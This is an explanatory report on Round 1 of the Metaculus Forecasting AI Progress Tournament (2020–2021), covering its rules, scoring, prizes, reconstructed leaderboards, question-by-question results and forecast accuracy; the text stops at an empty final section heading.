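# Round 1 of the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament (the Maximum Likelihood Round, 2020–2021)

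## Who ran the round, and its rules, scoring and prizes

The forecasting website Metaculus opened the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament, a contest in predicting the development of artificial intelligence, in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned it. The first of its three rounds, the Maximum Likelihood Round, took forecasts until mid-February 2021 on AI benchmarks (standard tests researchers use to compare systems), computing hardware, the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv, and economic indicators. The round had six-month questions, about mid-June 2021 or the nearest published figure, and six-year questions, about 14 December 2026. Only the six-month questions counted for prizes.

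### How Metaculus works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus as a place where anyone can put probabilities on future events and build a record of accuracy. It resembles a prediction market, but its users do not buy or sell anything. The site combines their probabilities and scores them once the answer is known.

On a yes-or-no question, a user sets a single probability with a slider. On a question about a number, the user spreads probability over a range of possible answers by positioning and stretching a bell-shaped curve (a logistic distribution). Someone who thinks two quite different outcomes are likely can add a second curve, and up to five in all, each with its own weight. The height of the finished curve at any point is the probability density there, meaning the probability per unit of whatever the question measures. Some ranges have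 closed ends, such as the range for a vote share, which must be between 0 and 100 percent. Where an end is open, the user can also put some probability on the answer landing beyond it.

Metaculus summarises these curves by percentiles. A forecaster puts a quarter of the probability below the 25th percentile and half below the median. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile holds the middle half of the probability and should contain the true answer about half the time. The true answer also falls at some percentile of each forecast. In one example from the site's help pages, a user gives a 7% chance to values below 136, while the community gives 83%. If the answer turned out to be 136, it would fall at the user's 7th percentile, meaning the user aimed too high, and at the community's 83rd, meaning the community aimed too low.

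Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, which means officially recording its answer. They apply the criteria written into the question and enter a value or note that the answer fell outside the range. If the facts stay too unclear, they resolve the question as ambiguous and nobody receives a score. In 2021 "ambiguous" also covered cases where the facts were clear but the question was faulty, which have had a separate label, "annulled", since April 2023.

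Metaculus kept two running aggregates of its users' forecasts. The Community prediction is public and based on the median, with more weight on recent forecasts, so it reflects shifts in opinion without moving much in response to a single outlier. The site hides it when a question first opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. The Metaculus prediction, which the site retired in November 2024, was a proprietary aggregate that adjusted each user's forecast and gave more weight to people with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the Community prediction, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108.

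### The commission, and the parallel contest on Hypermind

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, says the tournament was commissioned in 2019. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a $100,000 contract awarded in July 2019 in its grants database, under the title *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. According to Open Philanthropy, an external investigator, Carl Shulman, recommended the contract. The money may have paid for more than this tournament, since Metaculus also ran a smaller series of AI questions on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020.

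The tournament's home page, *Forecasting AI Progress*, set out Metaculus' plan to collect a "massive dataset" of AI forecasts over many time-frames, train models to combine those forecasts as well as possible, and use the results to map the future of AI. The announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, used the more modest phrase "proof of concept". The advisory board had six members. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Carroll Wainwright worked at OpenAI, and Wainwright was also a co-founder of Metaculus. The others were Joscha Bach of the AI Foundation, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index.

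Open Philanthropy also paid for a second crowd of forecasters. According to its grant page, it gave a $121,124 contract to Hypermind, a prediction-market company based in France and the United States, "to collaborate with Metaculus on an AI development forecasting tournament". Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* dates the award to March 2021. (Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a separate contract for $147,180 from the same month.) Hypermind's users bet on outcomes, and the company turns the bets into probabilities. In an interview, ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, Hypermind co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber explained the purpose by saying that sceptics who say AI will never do something are always wrong, that enthusiasts are usually far too early, and that governments need something more reliable than either.

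Prieto describes the questions as running in parallel on Metaculus and Hypermind, but this description fits Round 1 only loosely. The Hypermind contest described in ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021, with 26 questions and about $7,000 in prizes. It opened just as Round 1 was closing, and its 2023 horizon matches the third Metaculus round much better than the first.

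### Rounds, dates and eligibility

Each round had roughly 30 scored questions, and contestants had two months to forecast. The horizon, counted from the day the round opened, was 6 months for the Maximum Likelihood Round, 12 months for the Hill Climbing Round and 24 months for the Deep Learning Round.

Round 1 began on 14 December 2020 according to Metaculus' official rules, but on 9 December according to the tournament's home page and the archived listing, Metaculus' *Contests*. Forecasting closed in mid-February 2021. The archived listing gives the round's end date as 15 June 2021, which is evidently the date the six-month questions were about, not the last day for entering a forecast. The same listing shows the Hill Climbing Round running from 13 January to 15 March 2021 and the Deep Learning Round from 13 February to 16 April, so contestants could have worked on two rounds at once for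 much of the winter.

Anyone could enter, and the registration form appeared when they made their first forecast on a tournament question. To qualify for a prize, a contestant had to forecast at least once on every question in the round, including the six-year questions that would never affect the score. Questions that resolved as ambiguous were exempt. Each person could use only one account and could not forecast on other sites running the same questions, such as Hypermind. The two later rounds also required three comments, but Round 1 did not.

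In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a post from about the time the round opened, Metaculus said it made the unscored questions compulsory because it wanted a dataset of forecasts over many horizons, which is needed to measure how accuracy changes with the horizon. But a contestant could meet the requirement with a careless curve and lose no money. Metaculus promised to keep tracking performance on these questions and planned to use the forecasts in the essay contest, but neither gives the six-year forecasts the financial incentive that the six-month ones had.

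### The prizes

Round 1 paid $7,000 to its top five forecasters. The rest of the tournament's $50,000 in prize money went to the other two rounds, to the Bayes Prize for the best results across all three, and to the Dreyfus Prize for essays on the long-term future of AI.

| Rank | Round 1 (Maximum Likelihood) | Hill Climbing | Deep Learning | Bayes (all rounds) | Dreyfus (essays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
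| 1st | $2,200 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $2,250 |
| 2nd | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| 3rd | $1,300 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $3,500 | $1,250 |
| 4th | $1,100 | $1,250 | $1,050 | $2,500 | $750 |
| 5th | $900 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Total | $7,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $6,500 |

First place in Round 1 paid less than fourth place for the Bayes Prize, so the larger prizes favoured people who stayed for all three rounds. The Bayes Prize also had its own completeness rule, which required a forecast on every question in the tournament. Judges would award the essay prize solely on the merits of the writing, and entrants did not need to have forecast anything.

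### How forecasters earned points

Metaculus ranked contestants by "points", its main score until late 2023. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* preserves the formula in its version for yes-or-no questions, which is easier to follow than one for numbers. At any given moment a forecaster's score is

S = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

where N is the number of people forecasting on the question. L measures accuracy on its own terms. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on what actually happened, divided by 50%, so a forecaster who says 50% gets zero and one who is certain and right gets 1. B is the result of a notional bet against every other forecaster, and lies between −2 and 2. The two weights are

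a(N) = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 30 log₂(1 + N/30)

Beating the crowd matters more as the crowd grows. Its weight rises from 30 with 30 forecasters to 60 with 90, while the weight on the other part of the score rises only from 60 to 75. Both weights were probably a third lower in early 2021, because Metaculus then added a 50% bonus when a question closed. In May 2022 it dropped the bonus and multiplied all points by 1.5 instead. The change would not have affected the balance between the two parts.

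The accuracy part awards points for being right even when everyone agrees. In an older explanation of the system, Metaculus said it wanted the community as a whole to gain points when it was right and not when it was wrong. The betting part gives few points for agreeing with the consensus and many for dissenting correctly. It also gives people a reason to forecast hard questions, since a mediocre forecast can still earn points if the crowd's was worse.

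The site then averages the score over the whole time the question is open. The score is zero until a user's first forecast, and each forecast counts until the user replaces it. The *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". A user makes no forecast on day one, forecasts 40% on day two and 70% on day three, keeps it at 70% on day four, and moves to 80% on day five. On the site's present scale, the daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. Forecasting 70% on the first day would have scored considerably higher. The averaging rewards users for forecasting early, if they have something to add, and for updating promptly when news arrives.

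Metaculus advised contestants to report what they truly believed. This was sound advice for maximizing expected points because its scoring is "proper", which means that no other forecast earns more on average than the honest one. For example, if a user believes an event has an 80% chance, forecasting 80% earns an average of 28 points on the current scale, while forecasting 90% earns only 21. The higher forecast earns extra points when the event happens, but loses more overall in the fewer cases when it doesn't.

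*Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays an objection from Zvi and Ross Rheingans-Yoo that the scoring rule, though proper, gives the right incentive only about which probability to state, and not about whether to forecast or how much effort to spend. On many questions a user could gain points even with a forecast that was as wrong as possible, so someone maximising points would answer every question quickly. The concern about whether to forecast matters much less in Round 1, because anyone who wanted a prize had to answer every question. The concern about effort still partly applies, though competition for the five paid places gave forecasters some reason to work harder. Because prize money depended on rank and not on the number of points, a forecaster in seventh place near the close might reasonably prefer a risky forecast to one that reflected their actual beliefs.

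### The log score

Prieto's analysis sets aside the contest points and grades the aggregate forecasts with a simpler measure, the log score. For a question about a number it compares the density the forecast put on the true answer with the density of a flat forecast, one that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely:

log score = log₂(density at the true answer ÷ flat density)

On a benchmark question with a range from 50% to 90%, a flat forecast spreads its probability over 40 percentage points, or 2.5% per point. If a forecaster's curve has a height of 10% per point at the true answer, that is four times the flat density, and the score is 2. A height of 2.5% scores 0, the same as a flat forecast, and 1.25% scores −1. Each doubling of the height adds 1 to the score. A score of −8 means that the forecast gave the true answer about 1/256 of the flat density, or roughly 0.01%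 per point.

Making a probability curve half as wide doubles its height at the centre, which adds 1 to the score if the answer lands there. It also lowers the probability in the tails, so an answer that lands there can reduce the score by several points. When scores are averaged, one score of −8 cancels four scores of 2.

Prieto does not state the base of the logarithm. Base 2 is more likely, because Metaculus's scores of that period used it and the site switched to natural logarithms only with the new scores of late 2023. The base affects the size of a score but not its sign. With natural logarithms, a fourfold density would score about 1.4, and −8 would mean about 1/3,000 of the flat density. Metaculus now adds a thin flat layer to every curve, which keeps base-2 scores from falling much below −6.6 when the answer is inside the range. The curve has no height beyond an open end, so for answers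 there the site scores the total probability the forecaster placed beyond that end, as if the question were a yes-or-no one, according to the current edition of Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*.

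## Who took part and who won

Between 35 and 100 people forecast on each of the 24 resolved six-month questions that Prieto analysed. The median was 65, and people entered about three forecasts each. The median fell to 39 people on the second round's resolved questions and 31 on the third's.

Round 1 did not require comments, and few forecasters explained their reasoning in public. Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2020), a question about the reading-comprehension test SQuAD2.0, had 60 forecasters and one comment. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* had 84 forecasters and four comments. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) had more discussion, with 61 forecasters and 11 comments. Prieto suggests that weak engagement may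 be one reason why the tournament's forecasts were less accurate than usual for Metaculus. The small number of comments is consistent with this but is weak evidence, since people competing for money had good reason to keep their best arguments to themselves.

The compulsory six-year questions also attracted many forecasters. Metaculus's 2020 question about AI safety papers from 2021 through 2026 has 79 forecasters, nearly as many as the six-month version. But it stayed open until February 2025, so some of them may have joined long after the round ended.

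In the later rounds, a small core of people did most of the forecasting. Metaculus' leaderboards show that in the second round, 40 of the 94 accounts answered only one question and 20 answered all 24 scored questions. In the third round, 25 of the 76 accounts answered all 26 scored questions. Participation in Round 1 is harder to count because its leaderboard has serious problems.

### The archived leaderboard

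Metaculus does not name the prizewinners on the tournament's home page, saying only that it determined them from an older leaderboard and that staff would contact them. Metaculus staff wrote in the *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* that they expected to pay all the prizes by 2022, although the third round's questions ran to February 2023. Without an announcement of the winners, it is safer to speak of top-ranked forecasters than of prizewinners.

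The results table on Metaculus' archived page for Round 1 probably belongs to a different contest. It lists datscilly in first place with 1,325 points, followed by Cory with 1,263, Vang with 1,249, PepeS with 1,198 and SimonM with 1,076.

The question counts are the first reason to doubt the Round 1 table. The top five have 43 to 45 questions each, but Metaculus lists only 29 for the round. Metaculus' newer page for Round 1 lists 51 questions (and dates the round to April 2020, eight months before it opened), so the table might cover a longer list than the one used for prizes. That would explain the high counts but not the low ones, because a longer list could not reduce an account's count. The account jack has 11 questions on the Round 1 table. On Metaculus' combined table for all three rounds it has 74, of which 23 came from the second round and 26 from the third, which leaves 25 for Round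 1.

The names on the two tables don't match either. The account chipsie has 300 points on the Round 1 table and did not enter the later rounds, so it should be about 44th on the combined table. But it is not among the 100 accounts there, the lowest of which has 65 points. Pazzaz and MariaSh each have more than 1,000 points on the combined table and did not enter a later round, but neither is on the Round 1 table.

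Metaculus has put a leaderboard on the wrong page at least once. Its archived page for a contest on COVID-19 lockdowns and its page for a survey of disease experts list the same 75 accounts with identical scores. A similar mix-up probably affected Round 1. The stray table may come from a contest held at about the same time, because chipsie, taskaryan and alexlitz, who are missing from the combined table, also appear on the leaderboard for the Salk Tournament, a Metaculus contest about COVID-19 vaccines.

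### A ranking from the combined scores

Metaculus's combined table for the Bayes Prize adds up each person's points from all three rounds, so subtracting their points from the second and third rounds gives their Round 1 score. For datscilly, this is 2,262 − 472 − 617 = 1,173. Only one of the resulting top five also appears in the archived table.

| Rank | Archived Round 1 table | Points | Calculated from combined scores | Points |
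|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | datscilly | 1,325 | Pazzaz | 1,192 |
| 2nd | Cory | 1,263 | datscilly | 1,173 |
| 3rd | Vang | 1,249 | Pablo | 1,147 |
| 4th | PepeS | 1,198 | onl | 1,141 |
| 5th | SimonM | 1,076 | MariaSh | 1,099 |

PepeS drops to seventh on the calculated ranking, Cory to 13th and Vang to 18th. SimonM, with 243 points, drops to about 40th.

There are good reasons to prefer the calculated scores to those on the archived table. The calculation gives no account more than 25 Round 1 questions, which is close to the 24 in Prieto's data. For accounts that skipped the round, the scores from the second and third rounds add up exactly to the combined score. MaciekK, for example, has 40 points from the second round and 107 from the third, which make up the combined 147. The question counts also add up, so this account took no part in Round 1, yet the archived table gives it 532 points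 from 21 questions.

A ranking reported outside Metaculus provides another check on the calculated scores. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Eli Lifland, who forecasts as elifland, reported being 15th overall before most of the third round's questions had resolved. Adding the calculated Round 1 scores to the second-round scores puts Lifland 13th.

This method can't recover everyone's Round 1 score because the combined table lists only 100 names. Bernhard, bc219 and BrentR lost so many points in the later rounds that they might have missed the table even with an excellent Round 1. Bernhard lost 1,113 points and could have come second in Round 1 without making the table, and the other two lost about 3,000 each. Their later results make a top Round 1 finish unlikely but possible.

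It is also unclear whether everyone in the calculated top five was eligible for a prize. MariaSh answered 24 of the 25 questions that counted. If Metaculus strictly enforced its rule about answering every question, galen would have moved up to fifth with 1,022 points. The tables don't show who met the rule, because they leave out the unscored six-year questions.

By the same subtraction, at least 37 accounts answered 24 or 25 of the scored questions, which gives a better idea of how many people took the whole round seriously. That is more than half the number who forecast on a typical question. Twelve of the 37 missed one question, and for many of them it was probably the one about COCO, a test of how well systems find objects in photographs. That question had 35 forecasters, while every other resolved six-month question had at least 52.

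### Skill and effort across the three rounds

PepeS came first on the combined table, narrowly ahead of Pablo. The Round 1 column below again comes from subtraction.

| Bayes rank | Account | Total | Round 1 | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | PepeS | 2,372 | 1,010 | 714 | 648 |
| 2nd | Pablo | 2,337 | 1,147 | 523 | 667 |
| 3rd | datscilly | 2,262 | 1,173 | 472 | 617 |
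| 4th | Cory | 2,185 | 866 | 590 | 729 |
| 5th | jack | 2,044 | 787 | 392 | 865 |

Here too, the ranking may differ from the list of people paid, because jack answered 74 of the 75 scored questions, missing one in the second round. A strict reading of the rules would give fifth place to Vang, who answered all 75 and scored 1,870.

Answering many questions mattered a great deal, but it did not guarantee a good score. Everyone in the top 13 answered at least 72 of the 75 questions, while Pazzaz, who led the calculated Round 1 ranking, finished 14th overall after answering only 25. SimonM answered all 75 and finished 34th with 601 points. BrentR answered every scored question in the second round and lost 2,666 points in that round alone.

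Results in other contests suggest that the leaders were good at forecasting in general. On Metaculus' leaderboard for an early COVID-19 contest, datscilly came second, Pablo third and jack ninth. For its successor, Metaculus lists Pablo first, Vang second, datscilly sixth and jack seventh. The top four in the Salk Tournament were elifland, Cory, Vang and PepeS. Metaculus later quoted datscilly and Jgalt, who came ninth on the combined table, as professional forecasters in a comparison with AI bots. It is hard to separate skill from diligence in these records, because most of the leaders also answered nearly every question in the COVID-19 contests. Still, the records make it unlikely that the AI tournament's leaders were simply lucky or owed their places mainly to specialist knowledge of AI.

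Performance within the tournament was less consistent. Among the 21 accounts on the combined table that answered nearly every question in all three rounds, Round 1 scores have a correlation of about 0.45 with second-round scores and about zero with third-round scores. The account onl is an extreme case, with 1,141 points in Round 1, 162 in the second round and −206 in the third. These correlations probably understate how far skill carried over, because the table includes only people with fairly good totals, so anyone who did badly in Round 1 had to do well later to appear on it. Even so, a high place in Round 1 was a poor guide to performance on the two-year questions.

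### How forecasters approached the questions

Lifland, who finished seventh on the combined table, thought the tournament mostly tested the ability to extend a trend and put a sensible probability curve around it. In at least one round, Lifland made an error, described in the retrospective as "basic", on the arXiv questions by extrapolating paper counts without allowing for seasonal variation. Researchers post more papers at some times of year than at others, so a forecast for December to June can be wrong even if it gets the annual growth right.

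Lifland also examined the accuracy of all the numerical forecasts on the elifland account, not only those about AI. Too many answers had landed where the curves had very little probability, so the tails were too thin. Lifland suggested adding a second, very wide curve with a small weight to allow for surprises the forecaster had not thought of.

Another leading account, Pablo, belongs to Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher by training. He and Lifland are both members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose *Team achievements* page lists Stafforini's first and third places in two COVID-19 contests. The Pablo account has the same ranks in those contests.

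The essay contest had more than 20 entries, according to Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*. Four people won the five prizes: AABoyles, steven0461, marius.hobbhahn and ege_erdil, who won two for essays on AI and economic growth. In a winning essay on recent AI progress, AABoyles found that systems had mastered the video game StarCraft and learned to write code sooner than Metaculus users expected, while progress in poker and protein folding had roughly matched their forecasts.

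## What was asked and how the questions resolved

The 24 resolved six-month questions in Prieto's data fall into four categories. Eleven concern the best published result on an AI benchmark as of 14 June 2021. Six concern how many papers on a given subject appeared on arXiv in the six months before that date. Three concern computing hardware, and four the technology sector's place in the US economy.

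### What the questions measured

Five of the benchmarks test vision. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and a system's top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which its first guess is right. Researchers use a smaller collection, miniImageNet, to test one-shot learning, in which a system sees one example of a category and must then recognise others. On COCO, a system must draw a box around each object in a photograph and name the object. As Hugging Face's *Object Detection Leaderboard* explains, the system also gives each box a confidence score, and the evaluation compares its boxes with the correct ones. The resulting score, average precision, is high only if the system finds most of the objects and makes few false detections.

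Cityscapes (street scenes) and PASCAL-Context (more varied photographs) require a label for every pixel. Their measure, mean intersection over union, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over all categories.

Four benchmarks test language. SuperGLUE averages a system's scores on several reading and reasoning tasks. SQuAD2.0 consists of questions about short passages, including some the passage does not answer. Its exact match rate is the share of answers identical to a human's. On WikiSQL, a system turns English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and gets credit when its query has the same logical form as the reference query. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a system predicts each word from the ones before it. The system is scored by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity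 of 16 means it predicts about as well as if it had narrowed each choice to 16 equally likely words.

The other two benchmark questions use composite indices that Metaculus defined in the question text, one for image classification and one for object detection. Both indices were above 100 in June 2021, so they are not percentages, and a five-point forecast error on either is not comparable to a five-point error on the ImageNet question.

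Two of the hardware questions use the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto doubts that these questions are very informative about AI, because supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The third hardware question is about how many points graphics cards score per dollar on a speed test called G3D Mark. IGM, which appears in the economic questions, is the ticker symbol of a fund that holds technology shares.

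The table gives the Metaculus prediction when forecasting closed in mid-February 2021.

| Category | Question | Median | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ImageNet, top-1 accuracy (%) | 86.53 | 86.46–86.64 | 86.78 |
| Benchmark | miniImageNet, one-shot accuracy (%) | 82.97 | 82.94–83.77 | 84.81 |
| Benchmark | COCO, average precision | 57.36 | 57.32–57.61 | 58.70 |
| Benchmark | Cityscapes, mean intersection over union (%) | 83.34 | 83.32–83.42 | 84.30 |
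| Benchmark | PASCAL-Context, mean intersection over union (%) | 58.95 | 58.94–59.01 | 60.50 |
| Benchmark | SuperGLUE, average score | 90.40 | 90.31–90.62 | 90.40 |
| Benchmark | SQuAD2.0, exact match (%) | 90.74 | 90.73–90.77 | 90.94 |
| Benchmark | WikiSQL, logical form accuracy (%) | 87.83 | 87.81–88.23 | 87.80 |
| Benchmark | WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 15.76 | 15.72–15.77 | 15.79 |
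| Benchmark | Image Classification Performance Index | 115.47 | 115.08–117.09 | 120.87 |
| Benchmark | Object Detection Performance Index | 122.29 | 119.73–125.81 | 121.81 |
| Publication | AI safety, interpretability or explainability | 257 | 224–289 | 260 |
| Publication | Multi-modal machine learning | 108 | 94–122 | 109 |
| Publication | Few-shot learning | 746 | 695–813 | 744 |
| Publication | Reinforcement learning | 1,700 | 1,587–1,815 | 1,590 |
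| Publication | Computer vision and pattern recognition | 8,713 | 8,339–9,201 | 8,207 |
| Publication | Computation and language | 4,431 | 4,110–4,842 | 3,938 |
| Compute | G3D Mark per dollar, best available graphics cards | 62.94 | 60.90–65.93 | 40.80 |
| Compute | Total TOP500 performance (exaFLOPS, or billion billion operations a second) | 3.17 | 2.87–3.99 | 2.80 |
| Compute | US share of TOP500 performance (%) | 30.28 | 26.03–36.31 | 30.55 |
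| Economic | Software and information services, contribution to US GDP, first quarter of 2021 (%) | 3.04 | 2.94–3.14 | 3.09 |
| Economic | Price of IGM ($) | 387.07 | 363.61–411.36 | 392.89 |
| Economic | Information technology and communications, weight in the S&P 500 (%) | 39.20 | 38.08–40.36 | 39.16 |
| Economic | US production index for semiconductors and related products, April 2021 | 199.82 | 197.98–201.86 | 198.80 |

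Metaculus advertised 30 short-term questions for the round, and its archive gives a total of 29 without a list of names. Five of those 29 are not in the table. Prieto included only questions with an unambiguous answer, so any that Metaculus annulled or resolved as ambiguous would be among the five. The total of 29 may also include some six-year questions. But one of the five was probably a short-term question with an unambiguous answer, because contestants seem to have earned points on 25 questions, one more than the table lists.

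The subject of that 25th question is uncertain. Three subjects appear in both later rounds but have no June 2021 question in Prieto's data: a language benchmark called One Billion Word, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and the largest amount of computing used to train an AI system. The missing question may have been about one of them, although Metaculus could have introduced all three in the second round.

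### The price of graphics cards

The forecasters' biggest miss was on graphics cards. PassMark's *Price Performance* chart divides each card's speed by the lowest price at the retailers it covers, so a card's score falls when that price rises. The Metaculus prediction had a median of 62.94 points per dollar and the result was 40.80, so a given amount of performance cost 54% more than the median forecast implied. The Community prediction was no better, with a median of 63.92 and a middle half from 60.78 to 67.6, according to Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*.

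Prieto blames the price spike that followed the start of the pandemic, and tentatively attributes the spike to supply-chain disruption and cryptocurrency mining. Contestants in the second round had another month to notice it, since their question closed in mid-March 2021. They still predicted 68.83 points per dollar for January 2022, which was higher than the Round 1 forecast for June. The result was 23.20. They seem to have extrapolated the improvement in the cards and expected normal prices.

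### The slowdown in language papers

Computation and Language is arXiv's section for research on processing human language. The Metaculus prediction had a median of 4,431 new papers there between December and June. The actual number was 3,938, below the middle half of the predicted distribution. The Community prediction was 4,391, and its middle half was wider but still began five papers above the result, at 3,943 (Metaculus, 2020).

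Prieto suggests that the timing of conferences may affect six-month counts more than underlying growth does. That fits the seasonal error Lifland admitted to, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasters did even worse over whole years, where seasonal effects should largely cancel out. For January 2021 to January 2022, they expected 9,582 language papers and the result was 8,066. For the two years from February 2021, they expected 21,083 and the result was 17,199. In a note on the one-year question, Prieto gives a simpler explanation, which is that growth was surprisingly weak compared with earlier years and the forecasters had expected it to stay exponential.

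The two aggregates were further apart on some of the other paper counts. The Community prediction for AI safety papers was 287, according to Metaculus, while the Metaculus prediction was 257 and the result was 260. For papers on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the Community prediction was 1,748 (Metaculus, 2020). The Metaculus prediction of 1,700 was also too high, but closer to the result of 1,590.

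### Betting on no change

The COCO forecast was very confident, with a middle half only 0.29 points wide. Its median of 57.36 was about equal to the best score at the time. Roughly a month after forecasting closed, a new paper reported a higher score, and the result in June was 58.70. The Metaculus prediction had implied about a 97% chance of a lower result. The Community prediction was also too low, though a little less confident, with a middle half from 57.35 to 57.85 according to Metaculus' page for the COCO question (2020).

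Prieto compared the new score with earlier COCO results and did not think it looked like a big or unexpected jump. None of the forecasters left a comment, so it is unclear why they were so sure the score would not change. The second-round forecast was also too low, and by more, with a median of 58.86 for January 2022 and a result of 63.30. Prieto again found no obvious jump in the record.

On SuperGLUE, a forecast of almost the same width was right. Its middle half ran from 90.31 to 90.62, and the median and the result were both 90.4. The Community prediction was nearly as accurate, at 90.5 on Metaculus' page for the SuperGLUE question (2020). The forecasts for WikiText-103 and WikiSQL also came within 0.03 of the results, though both results fell just outside the middle half. Over four months, the accuracy of a forecast this narrow depends heavily on whether a research team happens to publish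 a better system.

Prieto thinks the forecasters also updated too much on a few weeks without new records, both on PASCAL-Context and on the image classification index. The early forecasts for the index were close to the eventual result, but they fell while the question was open, presumably because no new records appeared. On PASCAL-Context, the forecasters settled on the existing record, but after the question closed, a new result beat it by an amount consistent with the trend of several years.

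### Late and conflicting answers

Metaculus took until the autumn to resolve seven of the 24 questions. In Prieto's data, three resolved in the second half of September 2021 (PASCAL-Context, the S&P 500 weighting and the GDP question) and four in the second half of November (miniImageNet, Cityscapes and the two indices). Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2020) gives 22 November as the resolution date. These delays affect any comparison of short and long forecasts, because Prieto measures a forecast's horizon from the question's close to its resolution. The four November questions therefore count as nine-month forecasts, although contestants were forecasting for a date only four months away.

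Prieto's data and Metaculus give different resolution values for the image classification index. For June 2021, Prieto has 120.87, resolved in November, while Metaculus now shows 118.29, resolved on 14 June. For January 2022, Prieto has 123.71 and Metaculus has 121.13. The gap is 2.58 both times, which looks more like a single change to the calculation than two separate errors. Both have 128.94 for February 2023. The object detection index also differs for January 2022, with 125.77 in Prieto's data and 124.32 on Metaculus, but not for June 2021.

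The Round 1 forecast for image classification was too low whichever figure is used, since its 75th percentile was 117.09. Most of the other results are also reliable. For at least a dozen questions, including all six paper counts, Prieto's figure matches the one on Metaculus, apart from rounding. For example, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020) gives 86.78, as Prieto does.

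Prieto could not match the Cityscapes figures to those on Papers With Code, a website that tracked the best published results on machine-learning benchmarks. Both the official result and the starting record implied by the question's description differed from the site's figures. The Community prediction was below the site's best score the whole time the question was open. The forecasters may have been predicting a different set of results from the one Prieto looked up, so their miss of about one point is weak evidence that they underestimated progress.

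Metaculus' question about WikiText-103 (2020) covers several dates and drew 31 comments, far more than most questions in the round. In a note on the January 2022 date, Prieto wrote that the fine print restricted how a qualifying model could be trained. Papers With Code listed models that broke this restriction, so contestants had trouble finding the real record.

### The six-year questions

Metaculus told contestants that the unscored long-range questions might be the most important for understanding the future of AI. They are due to resolve on 14 December 2026. Three concern benchmarks that also had six-month questions.

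| Question for December 2026 | Last Community prediction (median) | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Image Classification Performance Index | 204 | 128.94 (February 2023) |
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy (%) | 93.7 | 88.30 (January 2022) |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 9.14 | 14.8 (January 2022) |

A fourth question, on the number of AI safety papers from 2021 through 2026, also belongs to the round.

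Forecasting has closed on all three benchmark questions. Metaculus closed the questions on the image classification index and WikiText-103 on 13 February 2025 and lists both as awaiting resolution. Metaculus' page for the long-range ImageNet question (2020) gives a scheduled resolution date of 13 December 2026, which the other two questions share. Because people could keep forecasting for years after Round 1 ended, the medians in the table do not show what contestants believed in early 2021.

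The forecast of 204 for the image classification index in December 2026 looks high. The index rose by 8 to 11 points between June 2021 and February 2023, depending on which June figure is right. It would have to rise three to four times as fast after February 2023 to reach 204, and roughly twice as fast to reach even the forecast's 25th percentile, 176. For WikiText-103, Metaculus gives the middle half of the forecast as 6.84 to 11.8. The best qualifying result was still 14.8 in February 2023.

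The answers will be harder to find than they were in 2021, because Papers With Code has closed. *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), by Codesota, a would-be successor to the site, says that Meta shut it down in July 2025 and that its address now leads to a Hugging Face page without the leaderboards. Coursera gives the shutdown date as 24 July.

Parts of the record survive. Papers With Code 2's *Object Detection* page draws on an archive of the old site, including its COCO results, and the new site accepts submissions. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a separate revival by a member of Hugging Face's open-source team. A week after its launch in May 2026, it had about 3,000 results, including some for COCO, and was gradually adding more, starting with models available in Hugging Face's software library.

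Metaculus could resolve the ImageNet and WikiText-103 questions by starting from an archived record and searching newer papers for a better result. For WikiText-103, it would also have to check that each model met the training restriction. The image classification index requires a current record for every benchmark in it, so a gap in the sources for any one benchmark could delay the answer or leave the question ambiguous.

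## How accurate the forecasts were, and whether they were biased

These Round 1 figures are calculated from the question-by-question data behind Prieto's published averages, which combine all three rounds. On the round's 24 resolved six-month questions, the Metaculus prediction had a mean log score of 0.80 and a median of 0.97, and it beat a flat forecast on 18. The scores are in base 2, so the median means the prediction put about twice as much probability density on the actual outcome as a flat forecast would.

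The mean depends heavily on three questions. The graphics-card question scored −8.07, while WikiText-103 and WikiSQL, two benchmarks whose records barely changed, scored 5.92 and 5.94. The mean would be 1.19 without the graphics-card question, 0.33 without the two benchmarks, and 0.73 without all three. The errors therefore roughly cancel, but one more surprise of either kind would have changed the overall result a lot.

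### Round 1 by category

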